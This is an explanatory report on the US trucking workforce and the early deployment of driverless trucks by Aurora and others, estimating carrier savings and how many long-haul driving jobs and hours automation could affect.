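# Driverless trucks, rural trucking jobs and the weakness of truckers' opposition

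## Long-haul trucking and the people who do it

Long-haul trucking moves freight by road over more than about 150 miles, and drivers often spend nights away from home. Trucks of all kinds brought in $906 billion in 2024, about 77 percent of American freight revenue, according to trade-association figures in Phenomenal World's *The Window of Opportunity in Trucking* (2026), an essay on the industry's labour politics. In 2025 trucks with nobody at the wheel began hauling paying freight on Texas highways, and they are now spreading across the southern states. The threat to drivers depends on who does the long highway runs, who employs them and which of their hours are paid.

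### Counting the drivers

Arguments about automation often start from a figure of roughly two million truck drivers. That figure covers everyone who drives a heavy truck for a wage, including local drivers who sleep at home. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) puts it at 2,062,040 for May 2025, excluding the self-employed. The bureau's career guide, *Heavy and Tractor-trailer Truck Drivers*, includes them and lists 2,235,100 jobs in 2024, 7 percent of them held by the self-employed. Only 40 percent of the jobs were at trucking companies. Wholesalers, manufacturers and builders accounted for another quarter.

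The long-haul group is much smaller, and no official survey counts it because the government classifies drivers by the weight of their vehicle, not by how far they drive. The National Academies' *Pay and Working Conditions in the Long-Distance Truck and Bus Industries* (2024), a study that Congress ordered, estimates that there were about 425,000 long-haul drivers in 2017, or one in five of the national total. It assumes that 57.8 percent of the roughly 737,000 people employed by long-distance truckload companies that year drove heavy trucks.

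That figure is closer to a minimum than a full count. The headcount was six years older than the national total beside it. It omits drivers who own their trucks, whose number the committee found unclear, and long-distance drivers who work for retailers, food distributors and carriers of smaller shipments. The career guide describes most tractor-trailer drivers as long-haul drivers, which is hard to reconcile with one in five, but it gives no number. Any estimate of threatened jobs is subject to this uncertainty, whatever the assumptions about technology.

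### Who runs the trucks

A private fleet moves its owner's goods. Walmart's had 12,663 tractors in 2024 and PepsiCo's had 11,618, by Phenomenal World's count. A for-hire carrier is paid to move other people's freight. About 900,000 heavy-truck drivers worked for such companies in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Truck Transportation*.

For-hire carriers mostly specialise by shipment size. Truckload carriers take one customer's full trailer from door to door, then go wherever the next load is. Less-than-truckload carriers combine many customers' goods, sort them at their own terminals and run trailers between those terminals on regular schedules. As the National Academies explain, less-than-truckload drivers therefore have familiar routes and more predictable time at home, while truckload drivers often have neither. Phenomenal World estimates that truckload accounts for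 85 to 90 percent of for-hire volume.

The industry is also highly fragmented, and has been since Congress lifted most controls on prices and entry in 1980. More than 580,000 interstate carriers were on the federal register in 2025, and more than 90 percent of them had fewer than ten trucks. FleetOwner's *Trucking By the Numbers 2025 Overview* (2025), using figures from the American Trucking Associations, the main trade group, reports that 52.9 percent of carriers had only one truck.

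These figures are uncertain. FleetOwner's previous edition put 99.5 percent of carriers at ten trucks or fewer, compared with 91.5 percent a year later. The industry is unlikely to have changed that much in a year, so the counting method probably did. The registrations also include duplicates. A consultant cited by Phenomenal World estimates that 10 to 20 percent belong to "chameleon carriers", which re-register under a new name to shed a bad safety record. A count of companies is also a poor guide to where drivers work, since J.B. Hunt alone runs about 20,000 tractors. Still, no carrier dominates long-distance general truckload freight, where the National Academies found that the four largest took about 15 percent of revenue in 2017.

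Owner-operators are drivers who own or lease their truck and operate as a business. Some hold their own federal operating authority and find their own freight, while others lease themselves and the truck to a larger carrier that supplies the loads. Businesses without employees, nearly all of them owner-operators, took in 20 percent of trucking revenue in 2022, up from 16.5 percent in 2013. In 2025, 54 percent of the fleets in an industry survey used owner-operators in some capacity, according to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking.

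A one-truck business has no sales department, so it depends on brokers, which match shippers with carriers for a fee. Brokers handled about 6 percent of truck shipments in 2000 and now handle about a third. In May 2026, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that federal law does not shield a broker from state claims over a crash if the broker negligently chose an unsafe carrier. Phenomenal World expects the ruling to push brokers, and the small carriers that rely on them, to consolidate.

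### One load, from shipper to receiver

Hours-of-service rules shape a trucker's workday. Under the *Summary of Hours of Service Regulations* from the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates truck safety, a driver may drive for at most 11 hours after 10 consecutive hours off duty, and must take a 30-minute break after 8 hours of driving. All the driving has to fit within 14 hours of coming on duty, and those 14 hours include time when the truck isn't moving. Drivers are also limited to 60 hours on duty in seven days, or 70 in eight. Since 2017, most trucks have had to carry an electronic device that logs the hours.

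Suppose a factory has a full trailer for a warehouse 600 miles away. The factory offers the load directly to a truckload carrier or to a broker, who may post it on an online load board where carriers bid the price down. The carrier's dispatcher assigns the load to an employee driver who earns 60 cents for each loaded mile. (The distance and mileage rate are invented for illustration.)

The driver comes on duty at 6 a.m., inspects the truck and drives 50 miles empty to the factory. The loading dock is behind schedule, so loading takes three hours. The driver checks the weight and the paperwork and leaves at 10:30. The 14-hour clock runs out at 8 p.m. After the compulsory break, that leaves nine hours of driving, or 540 miles at 60 miles an hour. The driver has to stop 60 miles short of the warehouse and park for ten hours. The next morning, the driver takes an hour to get there, and the warehouse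 staff take two more to unload. If loading had taken one hour instead of three, the driver would have arrived the evening before.

| Task | Hours on duty | Mileage pay |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting the truck | 0.5 | None |
| Driving empty to the factory | 1 | None |
| Waiting for loading | 3 | None |
| Driving with the load | 10 | $360 |
| Waiting for unloading | 2 | None |
| **Total** | **16.5** | **$360, or about $22 an hour** |

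The driver's pay works out to $36 for each hour at the wheel, but only about $22 an hour over the whole job, not counting the night in the cab.

The trip in this example is bad but not unusual. Non-driving duties take up a third of the driver's working hours. *Safe Rates and Unpaid Labor* (2020), which drew on a 2010 survey of long-haul drivers, found that these duties took up roughly 27 percent of the average driver's working hours and usually went unpaid. Some carriers do pay for empty miles, and many arrange for drivers to drop one trailer and hook up another, which removes most of the wait. According to the National Academies, extra pay for delay, or "detention", usually starts only after two hours. About 70 percent of truckload carriers in a 2018 survey offered some, though they had chosen to take part.

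Carriers pay by the mile because it rewards steady work from a driver who is 400 miles from the office and unsupervised. It also gives the carrier a known cost per load and, as the National Academies point out, moves the risk of delay onto the driver. One driver told the committee's interviewers, "The truck don't make no money unless the wheels are turning." Federal law makes this arrangement easier by exempting interstate trucking from the overtime pay that most employees can claim.

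An owner-operator has more money at stake on the same trip. At $2.50 a mile, a rate the committee uses as an example, an independent would gross $1,500. Equipment, repairs, tyres and insurance averaged 77.5 cents a mile across the fleets in *Analysis of the Operational Costs of Trucking* (2026), published by the American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI), the trucking industry's research body. At that rate, the 650 miles driven would cost about $500 before fuel. A driver who had leased the truck to a carrier might receive 65 percent of the $1,500 and would still have to pay for the truck.

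The government may relax its limits on truckers' hours. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Hours of Service Pilot Programs* (2026) describes two pilot programmes that FMCSA plans for 2027. One would let drivers pause the 14-hour limit, and the other would let them split their sleeper-berth rest in new ways. According to Garner-Bunch's *Rethinking the clock* (2026), detention is among the problems the programmes are meant to ease. A one-hour pause at the factory would have got the driver in the example to the warehouse that night, but the wait would still have been unpaid.

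### Pay, schooling and origin

Truck driving pays fairly well for a job that needs no degree. Heavy-truck drivers earned a mean wage of $59,710 a year in May 2025 and a median of $28.19 an hour, compared with $24.51 for all workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Pay varies widely among drivers; a year earlier, the lowest-paid tenth earned less than $38,640 and the highest-paid tenth more than $78,800.

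The hourly figure probably overstates what long-haul drivers earn per hour. The bureau converts between hourly and annual pay using a year of 2,080 hours, or 40 hours a week, and long-haul drivers may legally work far more than that. For example, a driver who worked 3,000 hours for the mean annual wage would make about $20 an hour. Nobody knows how typical that is, because there are no nationally representative data on how carriers pay their employee drivers. The Aspen Institute's *Driving the Economy* (2025) reports that long-haul pay has fallen by as much as half since deregulation.

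ATRI reports that average weekly driver wages passed $1,300 for the first time in January and February 2026, then slipped in March and April. Freight rates also rose early in the year. ATRI attributes the rise mainly to trucks and carriers having left the market, while Phenomenal World also cites strong new demand from the construction of data centres. Employment in long-distance trucking remained below its 2024 level and well below its pre-pandemic level, so driverless trucks are arriving in an industry that had already lost drivers for other reasons.

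Becoming a long-haul trucker takes only months. Most employers want a high-school diploma, and many recruits take a three-to-six-month course at a community college or private driving school. They then need a commercial driver's licence, which states issue after a knowledge test and a road test, and must have a medical examination every two years. New drivers typically spend several weeks on the road with an experienced driver. Federal rules generally bar drivers under 21 from interstate work, although in 2021 Congress ordered a pilot programme for those aged 18 to 21.

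Immigrants are an important part of the trucking workforce, and the federal government is now pushing many of them out. About 200,000 people hold "non-domiciled" licences, which states issue to foreign nationals with permission to work. Phenomenal World reports that a rule change in March 2026 will disqualify an estimated 97 percent of them, and that stricter enforcement of an English-language requirement had taken almost 10,000 drivers off the road by the end of 2025. J.B. Hunt expects the two measures together to remove between 214,000 and 437,000 active licence holders over two or three years. The essay presents this as 5.6 to 11.4 percent of heavy-truck drivers, but those percentages imply a base of about 3.8 million people, nearly twice the number employed as drivers, so many of those who lose a licence may not have been driving a heavy truck for a living. Even so, immigration policy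 could take more drivers off the road in the next few years than automation does, which will make the effect of automation harder to see.

### What a driverless truck would take over

A driverless truck drives itself on approved routes, with nobody on board responsible for driving. Engineers call this Level 4 automation. The approved routes are mostly highways, so the factory's load would probably travel in three stages. A local driver would take the trailer to a transfer hub, a yard near the highway where trailers switch between human-driven and driverless trucks. The driverless truck would cover most of the 600 miles without stopping for ten hours' rest, and a second local driver would finish the trip from another hub.

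The highway hours in that trip are exposed work, meaning driving that the technology could take over, whether or not anyone is laid off. Displacement is the loss of a job, or of the chance of one, because a machine does the work. The amount of exposed work can differ greatly from the amount of displacement. The long-haul driver might move to the local runs at either end, or might have been about to retire, and then the exposed hours would disappear without a dismissal. Or the carrier might stop hiring, and the loss would fall on someone who would otherwise have been hired.

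The highway hours that driverless trucks could take over are also the hours that earn mileage pay. Drivers would be left with loading docks, yards and city traffic, the work that pay by the mile covers worst. Less-than-truckload carriers already pay most of their local drivers by the hour. Truckload carriers might do the same, but they might also offer less.

The first question is how large the loss of jobs and pay will be, and how much of it will fall on rural areas. The second is why drivers have resisted so little given what they could lose.

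## What driverless trucks do today and what they save

Very few driverless trucks run on American highways yet. Aurora Innovation, the Pittsburgh company that began the first paid service, had 25 trucks running in July 2026, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). It hopes to have more than 30,000 by the end of 2030. The threat to drivers this decade depends largely on whether such growth is realistic, and carriers will buy the trucks only if they save money.

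### Trucks in service by late 2026

Aurora opened its first driverless route, between Dallas and Houston, in spring 2025. By early 2026 the company was running on ten routes in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona, including at night and in rain and fog, according to Yahoo Finance's *Aurora Innovation Touts 250K Incident-Free Driverless Miles, Targets 200+ Trucks in 2026*. The longest, described in Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026), covers about 1,000 miles between Fort Worth and Phoenix. That takes almost 17 hours at 60 miles an hour, so a lone human driver would have to stop for ten hours on the way.

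Aurora's trucks had covered 440,000 miles by June 2026, Chris Paxton reported in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (2026). Four human drivers together cover about that distance in a year.

A person also rode in the cab for most of those miles. A couple of weeks after the service began, Paccar, which makes Kenworth and Peterbilt trucks, asked Aurora to put observers back on board. An observer isn't responsible for driving, so the trips still count as driverless, but they save no wages. Aurora got around this by buying tractors from another manufacturer, International, and hiring Roush Industries to fit them with Aurora's equipment. Those trucks can run with an empty cab, but only a handful were in service as of late July.

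Aurora will miss its target of more than 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026. Production fell about six weeks behind plan, and the company now expects to reach 200 by the end of February 2027, according to Quartr's *Aurora Innovation Q3 2026 earnings summary*. By the time of that report, Roush had built just over 20 of the new trucks. The plan was to reach 20 a week in early December, which would add only about 80 more before the new year. Revenue is also behind the company's July forecast of $8 million for the last quarter of 2026, since its latest forecast of about $9 million for the full year leaves only about $3 million for that quarter.

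Two months is a short delay for a new vehicle, and Aurora met a much smaller target the year before. Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (2025) reported that the company had five trucks in the autumn of 2025 and expected ten by the end of the year. Aurora reached ten that December.

A lack of demand doesn't seem to be holding Aurora back. Customers have contracted for all of the first 200 trucks. Hirschbach Motor Lines, an Iowa carrier, signed a memorandum of understanding in April 2026 to add 500 Aurora trucks to its fleet in 2027 and 2028. Charger Logistics later signed a non-binding memorandum for another 500, which is better evidence of interest than of sales.

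Kodiak AI, Aurora's main American rival, started away from the highways. Its driverless trucks work in the Permian Basin oil region of west Texas and New Mexico, much of the time on private roads. Haberler's *Kodiak AI hisseleri yükseldi* (2026), a Turkish news report, says they did 40,000 hours of paid driverless work in the second quarter of 2026. Doing that in one quarter would take 18 trucks running day and night, so the figure may be a running total. Either way, this is industrial hauling and replaces few long-haul drivers.

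Kodiak plans to start driverless highway service by the end of 2026, beginning with Dallas to Houston. Its trucks were already completing that trip without the safety observer taking control, the company told Heavy Duty Trucking (*Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks*, 2026). In September, Kodiak AI (2026) reported that its safety case, the argument and evidence that the truck is safe enough to run alone, was 93 percent ready by its own measure. Kodiak had still not launched the service on December 1, when *Inside Kodiak AI’s push toward driverless long-haul freight* (Fisher, 2026) described the company as nearing its highway debut. The Dallas to Laredo service that Kodiak and Charger began in October, reported in *Kodiak AI and Charger USA launch autonomous trucking between Dallas and Laredo* (Guthrie, 2026), therefore still needed someone on board.

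Volvo launched a service in Texas with partners in October, according to FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026), but doesn't plan to run trucks without people in the cab until the first quarter of 2027. It builds its trucks for autonomy in the factory and uses Aurora's system in them. Waabi, a Toronto company that also works with Volvo, had aimed to start driverless runs in Texas in 2025 but missed that date.

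Developers in China and Europe have tried two other arrangements, neither of which is close to replacing a driver on a 600-mile run. Several Chinese companies have tested convoys in which a truck with a driver leads others without one. The Swedish company Einride runs electric trucks without cabs in Europe, mostly on short trips between factories and warehouses.

### Who does the rest of the driver's job

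When the driver leaves the cab, most of the tasks other than driving pass to people along the route.

| Task | Who or what does it in a driverless operation |
|---|---|
| Highway driving | The driving system |
| City driving | The driving system on short approved stretches, local drivers elsewhere |
| Inspection before departure | Technicians at the terminal |
| Weigh stations | The driving system, still under supervision in tests in 2026 |
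| Fuelling | Terminal staff, or truck-stop staff in a pilot scheme |
| Loading and securing freight | Dock workers and local drivers |
| Breakdowns | The truck pulls over and remote staff send a repair crew |
| Paperwork | Dispatchers and software |

In Houston, Aurora's system already drives seven miles of ordinary streets to get to and from the highway, according to Aurora's *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026). The more streets the system can handle, the closer the truck gets to the customer's door and the less work remains for local drivers. For now, that work is substantial. McLane, a large food distributor, uses Aurora's trucks for the highway run and keeps its own drivers for the last mile.

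Fuelling is a minor chore for a driver, but it limits how far a driverless truck can go from its terminal. In Aurora's pilot, the truck drives itself in and out of the fuel area and truck stop staff fill the tank, according to Dallas Innovates' *Aurora Innovation Keeps on Trucking with Autonomous Freight Transport in North Texas*.

A driver also checks the brakes, tyres and lights before setting out. The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, which sets inspection standards for North America, has written a stricter procedure for driverless trucks. Trained staff examine the vehicle before departure, so that police don't need to pull it over for a routine check. Freight that can shift is a harder problem. Federal rules require the driver of an open load to recheck the straps within the first 50 miles and at intervals after that, but they exempt sealed trailers that the driver has orders not to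 open. Driverless trucks can therefore start with sealed box trailers much more easily than with flatbeds of steel.

Remote staff monitor the trucks but don't drive them. If the system can't resolve a situation, such as a lane blocked by a crash, a person can confirm what the cameras show or approve a way round, but the onboard computer still steers and brakes. If something fails, the truck has to stop safely by itself, because the radio link might drop out. A driverless truck also has to wait for a mechanic to make repairs that a driver might make at the roadside, such as fixing a loose hose, and the wait could last hours in west Texas.

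Other people therefore still do some of the driver's work. How much labour a driverless truck saves depends on how many trucks one remote worker can watch and how often somebody has to drive out to a truck.

### What a carrier saves

A driverless truck can save money by replacing the driver's pay with a charge for software and by running for more hours, since the hours-of-service rules limit only human drivers. A carrier can already keep a truck running longer by putting two drivers in one cab, but then it has to pay both.

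CFi.CN's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), a Chinese financial report on Aurora's second quarter, gives the company's two price targets. Aurora now acts as the carrier, controlling and insuring the truck, and aims to charge more than $2 a mile for the whole service. From 2027 it wants customers to move to a subscription at 85 cents a mile or more. They would buy and manage the trucks themselves and pay Aurora only for the driving system and related services.

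A carrier would pay the 85 cents instead of the cost of a human driver, which Aurora's *2Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2025) puts at about $1 a mile, citing ATRI. Over 100,000 miles, roughly what one driver covers in a year, the carrier would save about $15,000.

Longer hours save money by spreading the fixed costs of a truck over more miles. ATRI's latest average for equipment, repairs, tyres and insurance is 77.5 cents a mile. Repairs and tyres rise with mileage, so only some of that is fixed. Suppose the fixed part is 40 cents a mile for a truck that runs 100,000 miles, or $40,000 a year. (The 40 cents is an assumption for illustration.)

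| | Human driver, 100,000 miles | Driverless, 100,000 miles | Driverless, 200,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver or software, per mile | $1.00 | $0.85 | $0.85 |
| Fixed truck costs, per mile | $0.40 | $0.40 | $0.20 |
| **Total per mile** | **$1.40** | **$1.25** | **$1.05** |
| **Total per year** | **$140,000** | **$125,000** | **$210,000** |

A carrier that needs 200,000 miles of driving could use two ordinary trucks for $280,000 or one driverless truck for $210,000. The larger part of the $70,000 saving, $40,000, comes from owning one truck instead of two, which is possible because a driverless truck can run more hours. The other $30,000 comes from cheaper driving, since there is no driver to pay.

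Both parts of the saving are less certain than they look in the table. ATRI reported an average weekly wage of just over $1,300 for early 2026, which is about $68,000 a year, or 68 cents a mile for a driver who covers 100,000 miles. A carrier paying that wage would save nothing on labour with software at 85 cents a mile, unless benefits and other employment costs add more than 17 cents. Carriers that pay the lowest wages have the least reason to switch, unless Aurora lowers its price.

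The saving on the truck depends on how trucks wear out. If a tractor lasts a certain number of years whatever its mileage, doubling the miles halves its cost per mile, as the table assumes. But if it lasts a certain number of miles, the carrier has to replace it twice as often, and the purchase price per mile stays the same. Only costs that depend on time, such as interest and licence fees, would fall per mile. Both age and mileage probably matter, so $40,000 is likely too high.

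It is also unclear how many miles the trucks will cover in a year. Yahoo Finance cites a potential of more than 250,000, compared with 100,000 to 125,000 for a human-driven truck. The best evidence for this is one truck that, Aurora (2025) told investors, ran nearly 18,000 miles in a month, or about 216,000 a year at that pace. The fleet as a whole has done far less. Aurora's total rose from about 250,000 miles in January 2026 to 440,000 in June, or less than 40,000 a month. If ten trucks shared those miles, each averaged under 4,000 a month, less than half of what a human-driven truck covers. The real number of trucks varied, and a new fleet spends time on tests that a mature one won't need. But running day and night also requires return loads and warehouses that accept freight at 3 a.m., which better software can't provide.

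Transfer hubs will also reduce the saving. Suppose a driverless truck covers 550 miles of the factory's 600-mile load. At 15 cents a mile it saves about $83, enough to pay a local driver for just under three hours at the median trucker's wage. At 35 cents it saves about $193, enough for nearly seven hours. That money has to cover the extra work of taking the trailer to one hub and collecting it from another. A 200-mile trip would save too little to cover this work easily, which is one reason developers want long routes and terminals close to their customers.

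### What limits the pace

Aurora's immediate problem is building trucks. Roush refits tractors that International has already built, and is working towards a rate of about 1,000 a year. Much larger numbers would have to come from the ordinary assembly lines of companies such as Volvo and Paccar. Aurora expects more than 300 Volvo trucks to enter service in 2027. Paccar is working with Aurora on a factory-built truck, but Paccar's chief executive said in July 2026 that the company didn't yet plan to take drivers out of its autonomous trucks. A cautious manufacturer can therefore slow the spread of driverless trucks even where the software works and the law allows them.

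The driving hardware is getting cheaper. Aurora's second version of the hardware, which went into service in July 2026, should cost less than half as much as the first and last a million miles, according to *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (CFi.CN and Lockridge, 2026). That is five years of driving at 200,000 miles a year. MarketBeat reported in March that the tooling for this version can make about 1,500 units. The next version, which Aurora expects its partner Aumovio to start making in the second half of 2027, should be cheaper still. A fleet in the tens of thousands depends on that version arriving on time.

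Weather limits where and when the trucks can run. Within about a year, Aurora went from driving only in daylight to driving at night and in rain and fog. But all of its routes so far are in the South, and its plans for 2026 stayed within the Sun Belt. Snow hides lane markings and ice changes how a truck brakes, so a record in Texas is little evidence of how the trucks would perform in Minnesota in January. Even in the South, a carrier that promises delivery by a certain day needs a backup for days when the trucks can't run.

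Insurers have very little evidence about how safe driverless trucks are. Crashes involving large trucks killed about 5,900 people in the United States in 2022, and premiums have risen by about 4 percent a year on average, according to slides that Aurora (2026) showed the California Transportation Commission. Aurora presents this as a reason to buy a safer truck, and it may be right. But large trucks drive roughly 300 billion miles a year in the United States, or about 50 million miles for each death, and Aurora's 440,000 miles are less than 1 percent of those 50 million. That is enough to rule out very frequent crashes, but not yet enough to show that the truck kills fewer people than a human driver does. Aurora carries the insurance itself while it runs the service, but customers who buy their own trucks from 2027 will presumably have to find an insurer willing to price the risk.

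States also differ in what they permit. For example, Lockridge (2026) reported in *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* that California only began allowing tests of heavy driverless trucks in 2026.

Aurora also has to pay for this growth before it earns much. In the first nine months of 2026 it took in $6 million and made an operating loss of $767 million. In the third quarter its service had direct costs of $8 million and revenue of $3 million, so it lost money on freight even before research and overheads. Aurora had almost $1.2 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June and expected to use about $250 million in the last quarter. At that rate the money would last until about autumn 2027, although the company could raise more. Richard Mudge, a transport consultant, told TribLive (2025) that it would take another couple of years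 to know whether Aurora could make much money.

### How soon the numbers could matter

Aurora expects to have more than 1,000 driverless trucks in operation by the end of 2027 and aims for more than 30,000 by the end of 2030. But Benjamin Fong, who writes on labour and trucking, thought in June 2026 that meaningful deployment was at least five years off, which would mean mid-2031 or later.

The two positions are closer than they sound. A thousand trucks would be an achievement for Aurora, but even if each ran 200,000 miles a year, they would do the work of only about 2,000 human drivers, less than half of 1 percent of the estimated 425,000 long-haul drivers. On the same assumption, 30,000 trucks would do the work of about 60,000 drivers, which would be meaningful by anyone's standard. Aurora's schedule reaches 30,000 trucks only a few months before Fong's earliest date.

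To keep to that schedule, the fleet would have to triple every year for three years after 2027. Aurora is already late with its first 200 driverless trucks, and Volvo and Paccar, which would have to build most of the fleet, have yet to start producing them in volume, so a date after 2030 seems more likely than the company's. The order of events favours Fong, but that could change quickly if Volvo's launch goes well in early 2027 and Paccar drops its objection to empty cabs, because both companies already know how to build trucks in large numbers. Drivers on the busiest Texas routes could also feel the effects years before they appear in national figures, because the first 1,000 trucks will probably work on a few southern highways, where they could be a sizeable share of the traffic.

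## How much driving work could be automated

Estimates of the trucking jobs that automation threatens run from about 30,000 to two million. Most of the gap comes from which drivers researchers count and where they assume the trucks will be able to drive. If driverless trucks stay on southern highways, they could take over the work of roughly 30,000 to 55,000 long-haul drivers. If they can use every American highway in all weather, the figure is roughly 300,000 to 500,000. It could reach two million only if the trucks could also drive in cities and other people took over the rest of the driver's job.

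### Where the largest numbers come from

The largest estimates count nearly everyone who drives for a living. Center for Global Policy Solutions' *Stick Shift* estimates that a rapid switch to autonomous vehicles of every kind would eliminate more than four million jobs, including those of delivery, bus and taxi drivers as well as truckers. A table in the Economic Policy Institute's *Goldman Sachs economists predict that trucking will shed about 300,000 jobs* puts the number of threatened heavy-truck jobs at 1.34 million to 1.68 million, which is 80 to 100 percent of all such jobs in the country in May 2015. This range therefore assumes that a self-driving truck can do most or all of a trucker's job, on local routes as well as long ones.

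Kristen Monaco, an economist at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, listed some of the errors behind such totals in Fleet Owner's *Fewer drivers risk losing jobs over truck automation, study says* (2019). Some counts of truck drivers include delivery van drivers and sales workers who take orders on the road. Others include everyone with a commercial driver's licence, many of whom no longer drive. This last error can be very large, since more than 10 million Americans held such a licence when Viscelli (2018), in *Driverless?*, counted about 3 million trucks that require one.

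In a more careful estimate, Groshen et al. (2018) assumed that 60 to 65 percent of 1.53 million heavy-truck jobs, or 919,000 to 996,000, would eventually disappear. They based those percentages on the opinions of experts at Securing America's Future Energy, a group that campaigns against oil dependence and paid for the research, not on data about trips or tasks. Groshen et al. call the percentages speculative.

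The percentages also apply to a stage when trucks need no driver for most trips on nearly all routes. Groshen et al. expect such trucks to become available in the 2040s. For the stage before that, when trucks can drive themselves for part of some trips on a limited set of routes, they estimate only a tenth as many lost jobs, or about 92,000 to 100,000. The driverless trucks in Texas have reached that earlier stage, so the estimate of a million lost jobs is not a forecast for trucks like Aurora's.

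*Is a Driverless Future Also Jobless?* (Groshen, MacDuffie and colleagues, 2019), a later summary of the same research, puts the number of displaced workers at 1.3 million to 2.3 million over 30 years. That total covers cars as well as trucks, and includes taxi drivers, mechanics and parking attendants.

### Counting only long-haul drivers

Most developers are trying to automate long highway trips, so the estimate should count only the drivers who make them. Gittleman and Monaco (2019), in *Automation Isn’t About to Make Truckers Obsolete*, calculated that about a quarter of heavy trucks make hauls of 201 miles or more. A quarter of the country's heavy-truck drivers was about 450,000 people. Their 2020 journal article gives a maximum of about 400,000. Monaco gave Fleet Owner a range of 300,000 to 400,000 and said she couldn't tell how many of those drivers would lose their jobs. All these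 figures are rough estimates of how many drivers do work that could be automated.

The trip lengths behind the calculation come from a 2002 government survey of trucks. *Macroeconomic Impacts of Automated Long-Haul Trucking* (2025), a set of slides on a Transportation Department model of the whole economy, used the same survey and got a higher number. It classes 51.5 percent of drivers at for-hire carriers and 8.1 percent of drivers in private fleets as long-haul, about 528,000 people in total. The model then caps automation at 81.4 percent of that total, or about 430,000 drivers, because some loads, such as hazardous materials and cross-border freight, would keep a human driver.

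These results are close to the National Academies' estimate of 425,000 long-haul drivers, which used different data. The agreement gives some reason to trust the estimates, but two of them depend on a 24-year-old survey. The share of long trips may have fallen since then, for example if retailers have moved their warehouses closer to customers.

Viscelli, a sociologist who has studied long-haul drivers for years, used a different method to reach his estimate of about 300,000. He first asked which parts of the industry would find driverless trucks worth buying. The best candidates had long stretches of highway, few tasks for the driver besides driving, and companies large enough to afford the trucks. That ruled out most local delivery and specialised freight, such as heavy machinery.

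No dataset gives the number of drivers in each remaining segment, so Viscelli estimated it from revenue. He divided the revenue of the large carriers in a segment by the revenue that a typical driver brings in.

| Segment | Revenue of large carriers | Revenue per driver | Long-haul jobs at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truckload, ordinary enclosed trailers | $30.5 billion | $174,000 | 175,000 |
| Truckload, refrigerated trailers | $7.6 billion | $209,000 | 36,000 |
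| Less-than-truckload, between terminals | $33.7 billion | $266,000 | 51,000 |
| Parcels, between terminals | Not used | Not used | 32,000 |
| **Total** | | | **294,000** |

The truckload rows come directly from the division. For less-than-truckload, the division gives about 127,000 drivers, but many of them collect and deliver locally. Viscelli assumed that 40 percent drive between terminals, but reported that the share varies from about 20 to 45 percent among carriers. Across that range, between 25,000 and 57,000 jobs would be exposed. The parcel row is rougher still. It is based on the number of tractors that UPS and FedEx own, minus those that probably haul less-than-truckload freight, and some of FedEx's may only make short runs to airports.

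A more serious limitation is that the count covers only large companies, with 86 carriers in the first row and 32 in the second. It leaves out private fleets and the hundreds of thousands of small carriers and owner-operators. Viscelli excluded small operators because a business with one truck is unlikely to buy a driverless one. But that business can still lose loads to a large competitor that does, and Viscelli expects small carriers to cut wages in response. The 294,000 figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of jobs at the companies most likely to automate, but it is probably too low as an estimate of all exposed long-haul jobs.

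### Measuring hours on the road

In all these estimates, a job is either exposed or safe, but a transfer hub splits a single trip between a machine and two local drivers. Researchers at the University of Michigan and Carnegie Mellon University tried to measure the split in operator-hours, the hours of a driver's time each shipment takes, partly because nobody has a good count of the jobs. Axios' *Automation could send long-haul truckers driving into the sunset* reported their main result, that automation could affect 10 to 94 percent of those hours.

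The researchers started with the 2017 Commodity Flow Survey, a federal sample of 5.9 million shipments from about 60,000 businesses. They kept the shipments that travelled more than 150 miles by truck alone, which left nearly 1.5 million. Each has a statistical weight, which is the number of similar shipments it represents in the whole economy.

The survey gives the distance of a shipment and its rough origin and destination, but not the roads. The researchers therefore looked up a route in Google Maps, usually between the centres of two metropolitan areas. They classed every section with an average speed of at least 50 miles an hour as highway and everything slower as city or suburban driving. Then they applied that split to the shipment's actual distance. (For some trips within a state they took the split from a separate federal freight dataset.)

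The last step converts miles into hours. The method splits city driving equally between the two ends of the trip and assumes the driver takes 10 hours off after 11 hours of driving, as the hours-of-service rules require. Any rest that falls during the highway stretch counts as highway time.

On a hypothetical 1,000-mile trip, a driver covers 950 highway miles at 60 miles an hour and 50 city miles at 25 miles an hour. The city driving takes two hours, one at each end. After the first hour, the driver has 10 hours of driving left that day and covers 600 highway miles. After an overnight rest, the remaining 350 highway miles take 5.8 hours and the city driving takes the final hour. The second day's driving totals 6.8 hours, so the driver doesn't need a second rest.

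| | Driving | Rest | Hours counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 15.8 | 10 | 25.8 |
| City | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **17.8** | **10** | **27.8** |
| **Highway share** | **89%** | | **93%** |

Under this method, 93 percent of the trip counts as highway time, but the driver spends more than a third of that time resting in a parked truck. Counting only driving time, the highway share falls to 89 percent and the human part of the trip rises from 7 percent to 11.

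For estimating jobs, driving time is a fairer measure than trip time that includes rest. There is a case for counting rest, because a driver asleep at a truck stop in New Mexico isn't at home and can't take another load, and a driverless truck would make the stop unnecessary. But local drivers also need ten hours off between shifts. Counting only the rest taken during trips leaves those hours out, which exaggerates the highway's share of the work.

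Neither measure includes loading, inspections, paperwork or waiting. If those duties take up 27 percent of working hours, the average in *Safe Rates and Unpaid Labor*, the 1,000-mile trip involves about 24.4 hours of work. The 15.8 hours of highway driving are 65 percent of that total, which is still most of the job but far less than 94 percent.

### From 10 percent to 94 percent

The researchers then asked how much highway driving time would be exposed to automation if driverless trucks could run only in certain places or seasons. They built four scenarios, each including the ones before it.

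| What driverless trucks can do | Share of long-haul hours exposed |
|---|---|
| Drive within and between southern states | 10% |
| Also drive everywhere from April to September | More than half |
| Also make all trips over 500 miles, year-round | A further 33 percentage points |
| Also make all the remaining trips | 94% |

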